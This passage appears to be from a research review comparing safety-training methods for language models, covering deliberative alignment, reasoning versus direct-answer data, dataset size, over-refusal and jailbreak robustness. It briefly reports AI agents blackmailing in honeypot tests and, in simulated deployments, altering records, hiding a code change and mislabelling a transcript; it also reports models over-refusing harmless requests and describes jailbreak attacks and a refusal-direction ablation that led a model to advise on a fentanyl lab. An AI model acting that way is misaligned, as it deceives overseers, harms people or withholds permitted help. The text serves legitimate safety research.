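Two more arms would help separate the causes. In one, researchers would instruct the model to explain its decision fully, but leave honesty, norms and human authority out of the instruction. In the other, they would train on the dataset that produced the 3% result, with the explanations deleted and the actions kept. If the second arm also produced about 3%, the stated reasons would not be needed for that result, and the instructions must have improved the actions themselves.

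Kutasov and colleagues reduced misalignment further by putting an instruction to stop at nothing in front of well-behaved responses during training. A model can apparently learn more from the same good response when the prompt pushes it toward bad behavior.

### Advice on somebody else's dilemma

The advice dataset is the strongest evidence that quantity alone does not explain the effect. In these conversations, the user faces the ethical problem and the AI only gives advice. For example, a security architect for a power grid wants to let automated defences act more widely without human approval, because attacks now move faster than staff can respond. Claude declines to choose a threshold, explains why people who know the grid should decide, and suggests allowing automatic action only where it is easy to reverse.

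Training on three million tokens of such advice worked as well as training on 85 million tokens of honeypots, although the honeypots were much more similar to the test. The model trained on advice also did better on an older version of Anthropic's broad automated alignment assessment.

Training on the honeypots seems to have reduced misbehaviour mainly in similar situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on them and had a blackmail rate near zero, but it misbehaved far more often in unfamiliar situations than Claude Opus 4.5, which wasn't trained on them. Low misbehaviour rates on the honeypots also don't show whether a model fails in other ways. In later simulated deployments, Anthropic found agents altering records, hiding a code change and mislabelling a transcript.

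Variety may be part of the explanation. In a separate RL experiment, Kutasov and colleagues added tool definitions and more varied system prompts to ordinary chats containing harmful requests. The tools were never useful, yet the honeypot scores improved faster. The user's messages stayed the same, so this benefit came from varying the setting and not from new harmful requests.

However, Claude also used more policy text to create the advice dataset than was used for the honeypots. It used the constitution to choose the principles behind the scenarios, write the responses and revise them. The two datasets therefore differ in subject, amount of policy guidance and editing, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of any one of these.

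### Leaving out the rewrite

An ablation of the advice pipeline shows how much the editing matters. Claude generates a scenario, drafts the user's prompt, and revises it to sound more natural. It then writes a response with part of the constitution in its system prompt. A new instance of Claude reads the conversation and the relevant section of the constitution, then rewrites the response to follow that section more closely.

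Without the revision of the prompts, the misalignment rate was 2%, within the error bars of the full pipeline. Without the final rewrite of the advice, it was 19%, only slightly below the untrained model's 22%.

The ablation removes a second pass, in which Claude edits an existing response with a particular section of the constitution in view. The unrevised responses also drew on policy text, so the ablation doesn't prove that the constitution matters. The improvement could come from the constitution section, from having a draft to work on, or from longer and more careful explanations. A suitable control would have Claude rewrite each response to be as thoughtful and useful as possible, without showing it the constitution. If that control also reached about 1%, careful editing would be enough to explain the improvement.

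### One thousand examples against forty thousand

Open datasets for reasoning models vary much more in size. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025) took 50,000 requests from WildJailbreak for *SafeChain*, in equal parts harmful and harmless, plain and disguised. DeepSeek's R1-distilled 70-billion-parameter model wrote five responses to each, with no safety policy in its prompt. The researchers kept a request only if Llama Guard judged all five responses safe, then chose one of them at random. This left 40,000 examples, 45% of them with harmful requests.

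Wang and colleagues compared SafeChain with STAR-1, their set of 1,000 policy-based examples. They also trained on 1,000 examples made the same way as STAR-1 but with lower scores from the GPT-4o filter. Each cell gives the average safety rate on StrongREJECT, JBB-Behaviors, WildChat and WildJailbreak, followed by the average score on five tests of general ability.

| Training data | R1-distilled Qwen 1.5B | R1-distilled Qwen 7B |
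|---|---|---|
| None | 35.8 / 44.2 | 45.4 / 60.4 |
| SafeChain, 1,000 examples | 66.1 / 41.3 | 67.1 / 60.6 |
| SafeChain, 40,000 examples | 71.3 / 40.0 | 70.6 / 59.7 |
| STAR-1 method, medium scores, 1,000 examples | 76.0 / 41.6 | 83.9 / 57.7 |
| STAR-1, 1,000 examples | 90.3 / 43.0 | 93.3 / 57.4 |

Forty times as much SafeChain data raised the safety rate by only 5 points in the smaller model and 4 in the larger one, and slightly lowered both models' scores on StrongREJECT. Replacing medium-scoring examples with high-scoring ones added 14 and 9 points.

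The medium and high sets have the same teacher, policies and pool of requests, so comparing them is the cleanest test of filtering. But the filter scores safety, use of the right rules and soundness of reasoning, and any of these could be responsible for any difference in results. The two sets also contain different requests, and the high scores may have gone to requests that are easier to analyse.

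Wang and colleagues credit STAR-1's advantage over SafeChain partly to STAR-1's policy-based reasoning. But STAR-1 also used a different teacher, the full DeepSeek-R1, and contains only harmful requests, whereas a random 1,000 examples from SafeChain would include only about 450 harmful ones. SafeChain's filter also favours requests that its teacher already handles safely, a weakness shared by one of Lee and colleagues' datasets.

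Differences in training can affect safety more than differences in the amount of data. Two groups trained the same 7B model on the full SafeChain set, starting from nearly identical scores and using Llama Guard as the judge. Jiang and colleagues found that the trained model was safe on 53.4% of StrongREJECT and 61.2% of WildJailbreak, while Wang and colleagues measured 64.9% and 69.2%. These gaps of about 12 and 8 points are larger than the average gain from 39,000 extra examples.

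To reduce over-refusal, Wang and colleagues used GPT-4o to rewrite STAR-1's requests as similar but harmless ones, and DeepSeek-R1 to answer them. Adding 915 of these examples raised the share of harmless XSTest requests answered from 68.9% to 78.1%, averaged over two models, but reduced the safety rate from 94.0% to 90.3%. The number of training examples is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the mix of harmful and harmless requests.

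### The same requests without the reasoning

We can estimate how much the examples contribute on their own by removing the reasoning and keeping the requests and answers. Wang and colleagues did this with STAR-1 for three reasoning models and three ordinary instruction-trained models. The numbers are average safety rates on the same four benchmarks.

| Model | Untrained | Answers only | Reasoning and answers |
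|---|---|---|---|
| R1-distilled Qwen 1.5B | 35.8 | 54.1 | 90.3 |
| R1-distilled Qwen 7B | 45.4 | 79.2 | 93.3 |
| R1-distilled Llama 8B | 55.7 | 89.5 | 94.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B Instruct | 81.6 | 94.9 | 94.1 |
| Qwen 7B Instruct | 80.7 | 97.5 | 93.8 |
| Llama 8B Instruct | 85.0 | 97.7 | 91.4 |

Training on answers alone produced 34% of the full gain in the 1.5B reasoning model, 71% in the 7B and 87% in the 8B. All three instruction-trained models were at least as safe when trained without the reasoning, and the Llama model was 6 points safer. Requests and answers account for more than half of the improvement in most of these models.

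That part isn't purely an effect of data, because the gain in this distilled-policy arm of the grid includes whatever the policy contributed to the answers. The reasoning models may also have performed worse because of the mismatch between training and use that Chen and colleagues' results suggest.

Training on SafeChain's requests gave the opposite result for reasoning models. Jiang and colleagues trained two R1-distilled models on those 40,000 requests, paired with direct answers from GPT-3.5.

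| Model and training | StrongREJECT safety | WildJailbreak safety | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, untrained | 36.4 | 49.6 | 39.3 |
| 7B, direct answers | 95.2 | 96.8 | 14.5 |
| 7B, SafeChain | 53.4 | 61.2 | 39.6 |
| 8B, untrained | 46.6 | 48.8 | 40.4 |
| 8B, direct answers | 98.1 | 97.2 | 17.4 |
| 8B, SafeChain | 62.3 | 62.8 | 40.5 |

With the same requests and number of examples, training on direct answers produced safety scores 34 to 42 points higher than training on reasoning. Training on direct answers also cut the score on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, by more than half. Jiang and colleagues attribute the safety result to GPT-3.5's strict moderation, so the teacher model differed as well as the format. They didn't test over-refusal, so some of the gain may come from indiscriminate refusal.

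Both datasets include reasoning, which helped the reasoning models trained on STAR-1 but appears to have hindered those trained on SafeChain. The most likely reason is the difference in content. STAR-1's teacher had a policy to apply and a strict filter, while SafeChain's teacher reasoned without guidance, much like the weak default arm in Zhang and colleagues' experiment.

### From 100 examples to 80,000

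*Reasoned Safety Alignment* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to showing how results change with the amount of safety data. Its method, Answer-Then-Check, trains a model to summarise the answer it would naturally give, check that summary against safety policies, and then either answer or refuse. The user sees only what follows the check. The idea is that a jailbreak can disguise a harmful request, but the harm becomes obvious once the model plans an answer.

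An uncensored model wrote the planned answers to harmful requests, because ordinary models refuse to. Llama-3.3-70B then wrote the checks with policy information in its prompt. The full dataset has 80,426 examples, and 56% of the requests are harmless.

Cao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on random subsets. Safety is the average share of responses that Llama Guard classified as safe, across StrongREJECT requests in their plain form and under three kinds of jailbreak. The last column shows the average score on tests of mathematics, coding and general knowledge.

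| Training data | Safety | Harmless requests answered | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 93% | 78% |
| 262,000 WildJailbreak examples, direct answers | 74% | 92% | 72% |
| 100 Answer-Then-Check examples | 88% | 87% | 72% |
| 500 | 89% | 91% | 75% |
| 1,000 | 92% | 90% | 77% |
| 5,000 | 92% | 95% | 76% |
| 80,000 | 94% | 94% | 76% |

In Cao and colleagues' results, unsafe responses fell from 11% with 500 examples to 6% with 80,000, so the additional data removed nearly half of the remaining failures. They describe 500 examples as comparable to the whole dataset, which is fair in terms of the safety rate, but a developer facing many determined attackers would care about the difference.

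The amount of repetition also varies along the curve. Training ran for 15 epochs on the small subsets, with a smaller batch size, and for only two on the full dataset. Counting repeats, the 500-example run therefore used 7,500 examples and the full run about 161,000. The full run had 160 times as many distinct examples, but only 21 times as many counting repeats.

A model trained on even 100 Answer-Then-Check examples beat one trained on 262,000 direct answers, which is hard to explain by the amount of data. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reasoning, because GPT-3.5 wrote most of the direct answers and the two datasets use different requests. To reduce the difference in requests, Cao and colleagues trained a version on 63,000 examples using only WildJailbreak requests. It still did better against several attacks than the model trained on direct answers.

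The Answer-Then-Check paper also includes a deliberative-alignment arm, built from the requests in the full dataset with the same model writing the safety analysis. This arm checks the request instead of a planned answer. It was safe against 85% of PAIR attacks developed on another model and 96% of PAP's persuasive rewordings, compared with 90% and 97% for Answer-Then-Check. Changing what the model reasons about made a fairly small difference when the requests and the model writing the analysis stayed the same.

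The three datasets differ in almost every respect that might matter:

| | SafeChain | STAR-1 | Answer-Then-Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | 40,000 | 1,000 | 80,426 |
| Harmful requests | 45% | 100% | 44% |
| Source of requests | WildJailbreak | 18 datasets | Mostly WildJailbreak and three attack methods |
| Writer of the reasoning | R1-distilled 70B model | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-72B for plans, Llama-3.3-70B for checks |
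| Policy in the writer's prompt | No | Yes | For the checks |
| Main filter | Five safe responses out of five | Full marks from GPT-4o | Expected safety label and a consistent check |

### Ten examples

In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained s1.1-7B, a reasoning model, on small and full versions of three datasets, using as few as ten examples. Before this training, the model responded safely to 38.3% of harmful requests and answered every harmless XSTest request.

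| Dataset | Safety, 10 examples | Safety, about 1,000 | Harmless answered, 10 examples | Harmless answered, about 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 89.3% | 99.5% | 51.8% | 49.8% |
| STAR-1 | 98.2% | 98.4% | 30.2% | 49.2% |
| R1-ACT | 88.4% | 98.4% | 43.8% | 81.2% |

Xie and colleagues conclude that safety training mostly activates knowledge the model already has. This is plausible, since ten examples can't contain much new information about what is harmful. But the model trained on ten STAR-1 examples refused 70% of the harmless requests, so it may largely have learned to refuse anything that looks suspicious. The model trained on the full R1-ACT dataset, which includes harmless requests, did much better on them. The ten-example subset had no harmless requests. More examples helped here mainly by teaching the model when not to refuse.

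The wording of the examples also matters. Xie and colleagues had s1.1-7B rephrase each dataset in its own words before they trained the model on it. With DirectRefusal, rephrasing raised average general ability after training from 18.5% to 48.7%, while safety fell only from 99.5% to 96.3%. When training adjusted only a small set of added weights, the original examples gave no safety gain, but the rephrased ones raised the safety rate to 98.7%.

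That last comparison needs to be replicated, because the model trained on the original examples scored exactly the same as the untrained model on all three safety tests, which suggests that it had barely learned from them. Rephrasing may also have added explanations to very short refusals. Still, the result fits Jia and colleagues' suggestion that STAR-1 works best on models derived from its own teacher. A thousand examples can have a large or small effect, depending on who wrote them and which model is trained on them. Similarly, Baines and colleagues found that the make-up of the fine-tuning examples used after document training affected behaviour more than large changes in the amount of document training.

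### A size curve for each arm

Comparing two arms at one size can't show whether more data would close the gap between them. That takes a curve of safety against dataset size for each arm. If $Y_a(n)$ is the attack success rate of arm $a$ after training on $n$ examples, the value of reasoning in terms of data is the multiplier $k$ for which

$$Y_{\text{direct}}(kn) = Y_{\text{reasoning}}(n)$$

Suppose the invented rates of 35% for direct answers and 20% for reasoning came from 1,000 examples each. If every doubling of the direct-answer data lowered the direct-answer rate by 5 points, three doublings would close the gap. The multiplier would be 8, and a developer could replace the reasoning with 7,000 more direct-answer examples. If the direct-answer rate levelled off at 30%, no multiplier would be large enough, and reasoning would have an effect that more examples of this kind can't reproduce.

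The experiment would need four arms (direct answers, distilled policy, reasoning only, and reasoning with policy), each trained on perhaps 100, 300, 1,000, 3,000 and 10,000 examples. Each smaller set should be part of the next larger one, and all the arms should use the same requests, teacher and share of harmless examples. A filter that scores reasoning will select different requests from one that scores only answers, so the simplest solution is to keep only requests for which every arm's example passes.

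Experiments that vary dataset size should be run both with a fixed number of epochs and with a fixed number of training steps. Fixing epochs gives larger datasets more steps, while fixing steps means smaller datasets are repeated more. A conclusion that holds in both settings is unlikely to result from extra steps or extra repetition. Experiments should also measure over-refusal and general ability at each dataset size, because the ten-example STAR-1 model would look like a success on safety scores alone.

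With three training runs per point, the fixed-epoch version would require 60 runs. Wang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on STAR-1 in 45 minutes on eight A5000 graphics cards. If training time is proportional to the number of examples, all 60 runs would take about five and a half days on that machine. The actual time would be less because direct answers are shorter.

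## Does the trained model still need to reason when it answers?

A model trained with safety reasoning usually also reasons when it is tested. Comparing it with a model trained without reasoning therefore doesn't show whether the benefit comes from the training or from the reasoning it writes before each answer. Wadhwa and colleagues separated the two effects on commonsense questions by putting the explanations after the answers in the training data, so the model answered before it explained. A researcher can also train the model to reason before answering, then turn the reasoning off at test time.

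OpenAI describes deliberative alignment as training a model to deliberate over its specifications "at inference time", meaning before each answer. Boaz Barak, one of the researchers behind the method, argued in an online discussion in 2024 that this makes it fundamentally different from constitutional AI, and likened the difference to that between fast, intuitive thinking and slow, deliberate thinking. On this view, reasoning about the text of a policy lets a model with safety training only in English handle other languages and encoded requests. The original paper on the method didn't test this idea by removing the reasoning from the finished model.

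### Turning the reasoning off

The test needs two models trained on the same requests and answers, only one of which is also trained on reasoning. The researcher tests that model with its reasoning on and off. If its advantage over the other model shrinks with reasoning off, the lost part depended on reasoning about each request. Any advantage that remains comes from the training.

A model trained to reason before every answer may do badly without reasoning simply because the format is unfamiliar. Training it on examples with and without reasoning avoids this problem.

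Turning off a model's thinking mode may also fail to remove its reasoning. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025) examined Qwen3-8B, which has a built-in switch for its chain of thought. On competition mathematics problems, the model wrote an average of 11,394 tokens with thinking on and 4,062 with it off, so it was evidently still doing some of its reasoning in the visible answer. The same problem arises in a safety setting when Claude explains its choices with extended thinking off. An on/off test should therefore check what the model writes in the off condition.

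### A guard model trained in both modes

The closest published case is *Safety Through Reasoning* (Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien, 2025), which fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as a guard model to label requests and responses as harmful or harmless. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the reasoning for the training examples, with the correct labels in its prompt. The study trained one model on labels alone and another on reasoning followed by labels. It also trained a dual-mode model on a random half of the examples with reasoning and the other half without, using a marker at the start of each prompt to set the mode.

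The evaluation used standard safety benchmarks and two sets of custom policies, DynaGuardrail and CoSA, which the models had to apply from the prompt. DynaGuardrail includes bans on financial and tax advice. CoSA has policies for particular settings, such as a game that allows slurs. The scores are F1 for detecting harmful content, so higher is better.

| Training and test mode | Llama 8B, standard | Llama 8B, custom | Gemma 4B, standard | Gemma 4B, custom |
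|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 0.832 | 0.845 | 0.807 | 0.831 |
| Dual-mode, reasoning off | 0.847 | 0.855 | 0.816 | 0.831 |
| Dual-mode, reasoning on | 0.846 | 0.868 | 0.830 | 0.835 |
| Reasoning only | 0.841 | 0.878 | 0.830 | 0.834 |

On custom policies, the dual-mode Llama model beat the labels-only model by 0.023 with reasoning on and by 0.010 with it off, so reasoning seems to have helped both during training and when the model answered. On the standard benchmarks, the model kept its whole advantage with reasoning off.

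The smaller Gemma model gave a different result. Training on reasoning didn't help it with custom policies when its reasoning was off, and on the standard benchmarks more than half of its gain depended on reasoning at test time. These differences are small, and Sreedhar and colleagues don't report repeat training runs for the dual-mode models, so it's uncertain exactly how much of the gain comes from training on reasoning and how much from reasoning at test time.

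The results are more consistent on the two sets of custom policies. Turning reasoning on raised the CoSA score from 0.832 to 0.865 in Llama and from 0.797 to 0.842 in Gemma. It slightly lowered Llama's DynaGuardrail score and cut Gemma's from 0.865 to 0.829. CoSA's policies can contradict the rules the models learned in training, whereas DynaGuardrail's overlap with them more. Reasoning at test time may therefore be most useful when a policy conflicts with those rules.

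The reasoning also had to be longer than one sentence to help with unfamiliar policies. A Llama model trained to write a single sentence of reasoning scored 0.854 on custom policies, about the same as the dual-mode model with no reasoning. On the standard benchmarks, one sentence worked as well as the usual fifteen.

### How far does this apply to assistants?

A guard's task is easier in one way, because the custom policy is in its prompt. A model trained by deliberative alignment has to recall the policy from memory, and writing out the relevant rule might help. Reasoning at test time could therefore help an assistant more than a guard.

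But an assistant's reasoning can also do harm in ways that a guard's can't. A guard only labels someone else's text, while an assistant may start planning how to fulfil the request and reason its way into complying. We can't tell from the guard study which of these differences matters more.

Even for classification, reasoning doesn't always help. *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models* (2026) tested general-purpose Gemini, Claude and GPT models at spotping prompt attacks, and all of them had higher F1 scores without thinking. This doesn't contradict the guard study, because the models had small reasoning budgets and no specific training to reason about this task. But it does suggest that reasoning adds little when the instructions are already explicit.

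### Assistants that are safer without reasoning

At first glance, reasoning seems to make assistants' responses less safe. In the SafeChain paper, Jiang and colleagues varied how much existing R1-distilled models reasoned, without training them further. ZeroThink inserts an empty reasoning block, so the model answers immediately. LessThink inserts one sentence in which the model decides it can answer without much thought. MoreThink replaces the model's attempts to stop reasoning, up to ten times or until it has written 10,000 tokens. Each table cell gives the percentage of safe responses on StrongREJECT, then on WildJailbreak.

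| Model | Normal reasoning | ZeroThink | LessThink | MoreThink |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 36.4 / 49.6 | 99.7 / 89.2 | 94.2 / 64.0 | 42.2 / 52.0 |
| 8B | 46.6 / 48.8 | 99.7 / 96.8 | 98.1 / 70.8 | 61.3 / 52.0 |
| 70B | 55.3 / 67.2 | 99.7 / 98.8 | 99.7 / 94.8 | 86.9 / 73.6 |

Removing the reasoning made all three models far safer. Extending it also made them safer, though by much less, so the amount of reasoning doesn't fully explain the effect. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the models have a strong safety instinct, and that without reasoning they can't write the unsafe thoughts that lead to unsafe answers.

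This doesn't show that *safety* reasoning is useless at test time, because these models hadn't been trained to do it. They had learned to reason mainly from DeepSeek-R1's outputs, and Ren and colleagues' results suggest that practice at solving problems can teach a model to work around its own refusals. Applying ZeroThink to the same models after training them on SafeChain would test whether safety reasoning helps at test time.

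The scores also don't measure over-refusal. An empty reasoning block might simply prompt these models to refuse, as it probably did for the models that Zhang and colleagues trained on empty reasoning and fixed refusals. If so, ZeroThink would also make the models tested here refuse harmless requests.

Later experiments with Qwen3's thinking switch found much smaller effects. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) found that turning thinking on raised the rate of unsafe answers by 5.7 percentage points in the 0.6-billion-parameter model, 9.1 in the 1.7B, 2.5 in the 4B and 1.7 in the 8B, where the difference was borderline. *When Models Outthink Their Safety* (2025) also found more harmful answers with thinking on, using 2,000 WildJailbreak requests, and the increase was biggest in the largest model. *SafeRBench* (2025), however,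 found that thinking made mid-sized Qwen3 models safer and only the smallest and largest ones riskier. The studies used different requests and scoring, which may account for the disagreement.

### A model trained by deliberative alignment

GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, is a better test because its training included deliberative alignment. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) compared it with three other reasoning models on 2,500 harmful and 2,885 harmless requests. For each request, they generated 32 answers with thinking and 32 without, then recorded whether most answers in each set were refusals.

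Reasoning did not change the majority outcome for 70–97% of requests, depending on the model and the type of request. When it did change the outcome, three of the models tended to comply more with both harmful and harmless requests, while GPT-OSS-20B refused more of both. Reasoning therefore still makes GPT-OSS-20B safer against harmful requests, but it also increases over-refusal, and no model improved on both measures.

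This is only half of the on/off test. Without a version of GPT-OSS-20B trained on direct answers, we can't tell how much of its safety came from training on reasoning. GPT-OSS-20B also differs from the other three models in many ways, so deliberative alignment may not be the reason it became more cautious.

### Holding the reasoning fixed

Another way to test whether reasoning affects an answer is to keep the reasoning the same and see whether the answer still varies. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) did this in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* with GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen3-8B and two R1-distilled models. They collected 1,946 harmful and borderline requests, generated five chains of thought for each request, and then five answers from each chain. StrongREJECT's grading model scored every answer from 0 (refusal) to 1 (full compliance).

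Suppose a request has two chains of thought, and the answers that follow the first all score 0 while those that follow the second all score 1. The standard deviation is 0.5 across all the answers but 0 within each chain of thought, so the choice of chain of thought accounts for all the variation.

Fixing the reasoning substantially reduced the variation in all four models. In GPT-OSS-20B, the average standard deviation fell to 0.003, so the outcome was almost certain once the reasoning was complete. But this model's answers didn't vary much to begin with, because it refused most of the requests whatever reasoning it wrote first.

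Yamaguchi and colleagues then tested when the outcome became settled, using requests for which different chains of thought led to different outcomes. They cut the reasoning after each sentence and had the model write the rest ten times. The outcome became settled gradually in GPT-OSS-20B, but often by the first sentence in the R1-distilled Llama model. For a request about identity theft, opening with "I'm trying to figure out how someone might commit identity theft" led to an average score of 0.98, compared with 0 for "someone is asking me how to commit identity theft". The same openings had similar effects on the R1-distilled Qwen model, which learned from the same teacher.

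### Influence without policy recall

These experiments show that the reasoning influences the answer, but they don't show that this influence comes from recalling a policy. Neither opening sentence mentions a rule. They differ in whether the model treats the question as its own or as somebody else's, and that difference was enough to determine the outcome.

Fixing a whole chain of thought fixes its framing, any rule it cites and its conclusion together. A model that has just written that it must refuse will very probably refuse, whether it reached that conclusion by applying a policy or by reacting to an alarming word.

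The decision to refuse may even cause the policy citation. When asked how to equip a fentanyl laboratory, GPT-OSS-20B normally cited its policy on "illicit behavior" and refused. Yamaguchi and colleagues then removed a refusal direction, similar to those Nguyen and colleagues measured, from its internal activations. The model's reasoning then included speculation that the user might be a scientist, and the model gave the advice. The same internal signal therefore seems to affect both the reasoning and the answer. This is one example, though, and the intervention also reduced the models' general ability, typically by 5–30%.

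A more direct test would be to cut off the chain of thought just after the model states a rule, replace the rule with an irrelevant one of the same length, and let the model continue. If it refused just as often, it would not need to recall the correct rule to refuse.

### Is the decision made before the reasoning?

Ri and colleagues found that they could often predict whether a model would refuse a request before it had written any reasoning. They trained a simple classifier on each model's internal state at the first token of its chain of thought. Given one request that the model would refuse and one that it would answer, the classifier correctly told them apart 84–95% of the time. The first token itself was a much poorer predictor, so the classifier was using information in the internal state that the token didn't contain.

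They also measured how much the outcome could still change after part of the reasoning. If a model refuses with probability $q$ when it continues from a given point, their measure is

$$4q(1-q)$$

which is 1 when either outcome is equally likely and 0 when the outcome is certain. After the first 20% of the reasoning, the average was already below 0.2 in every model. For comparison, a model that refused 5% or 95% of the time would score 0.19. The reasoning often seemed to change direction later, but in about 74% of these cases the outcome was already at least 95% certain.

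These findings are compatible with the evidence that fixing the reasoning matters, because a model could settle most requests before it starts reasoning and still depend on the reasoning for the uncertain ones. Ri and colleagues averaged over all their requests, many of which may be easy to classify. Yamaguchi and colleagues' sentence-by-sentence test used only requests that a model sometimes refused and sometimes answered.

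### Reasoning only about suspected jailbreaks

If only some requests need reasoning, a model could learn to skip it for the rest. Shi, Wang and colleagues trained three small models to do this with *EASE*, a method presented at a 2026 conference. Each model first learned policy-based reasoning from an R1-distilled 14-billion-parameter teacher. The researchers then trained it to reason about 1,500 jailbreaks that had fooled the original model, and to respond directly to 1,000 plain harmful requests and 1,750 ordinary ones.

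The EASE paper compares EASE with direct refusal training and with its own version of deliberative alignment, which reasons about everything. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) for Qwen2.5-1.5B, in percent, and how often the EASE model reasoned.

| Test | Direct refusal | Deliberative alignment | EASE | Requests EASE reasoned about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT | 1.6 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.6% |
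| WildChat | 17.3 | 12.2 | 11.9 | 13.8% |
| DAN | 6.1 | 2.2 | 3.5 | 30.0% |
| WildJailbreak | 23.3 | 11.7 | 6.9 | 80.0% |

On StrongREJECT's plain requests, EASE almost never reasoned and was as safe as the model that always reasoned. Direct refusal training did nearly as well, so these requests leave little room for reasoning to help. The WildChat result is more interesting because EASE matched deliberative alignment there while reasoning on only one request in seven.

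EASE's advantage on WildJailbreak probably owes little to selective reasoning. A model trained only on the first stage, which reasoned about every prompt, had an ASR of 6.5%, within sampling error of EASE's 6.9%. Shi and colleagues credit the smaller teacher, whose reasoning may be easier for a small model to learn. Selective reasoning mainly saved computation, cutting the average response on a commonsense test from 272 tokens to 31. Shi and colleagues don't report over-refusal.

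EASE still reasons about most difficult jailbreaks, and Shi and colleagues didn't test whether it has to. They could force the model to answer WildJailbreak requests directly and measure the ASR again. If the ASR stayed near 7%, the benefit would come from training on the reasoning examples rather than from reasoning when the model answers. A rise towards 23%, the ASR after direct refusal training, would suggest that the model needs to reason about these requests. But the rise could also come from the unfamiliar format, since EASE isn't trained to answer jailbreaks directly. Training on a random half of the jailbreaks without reasoning, as in the dual-mode guard, would help separate these explanations.
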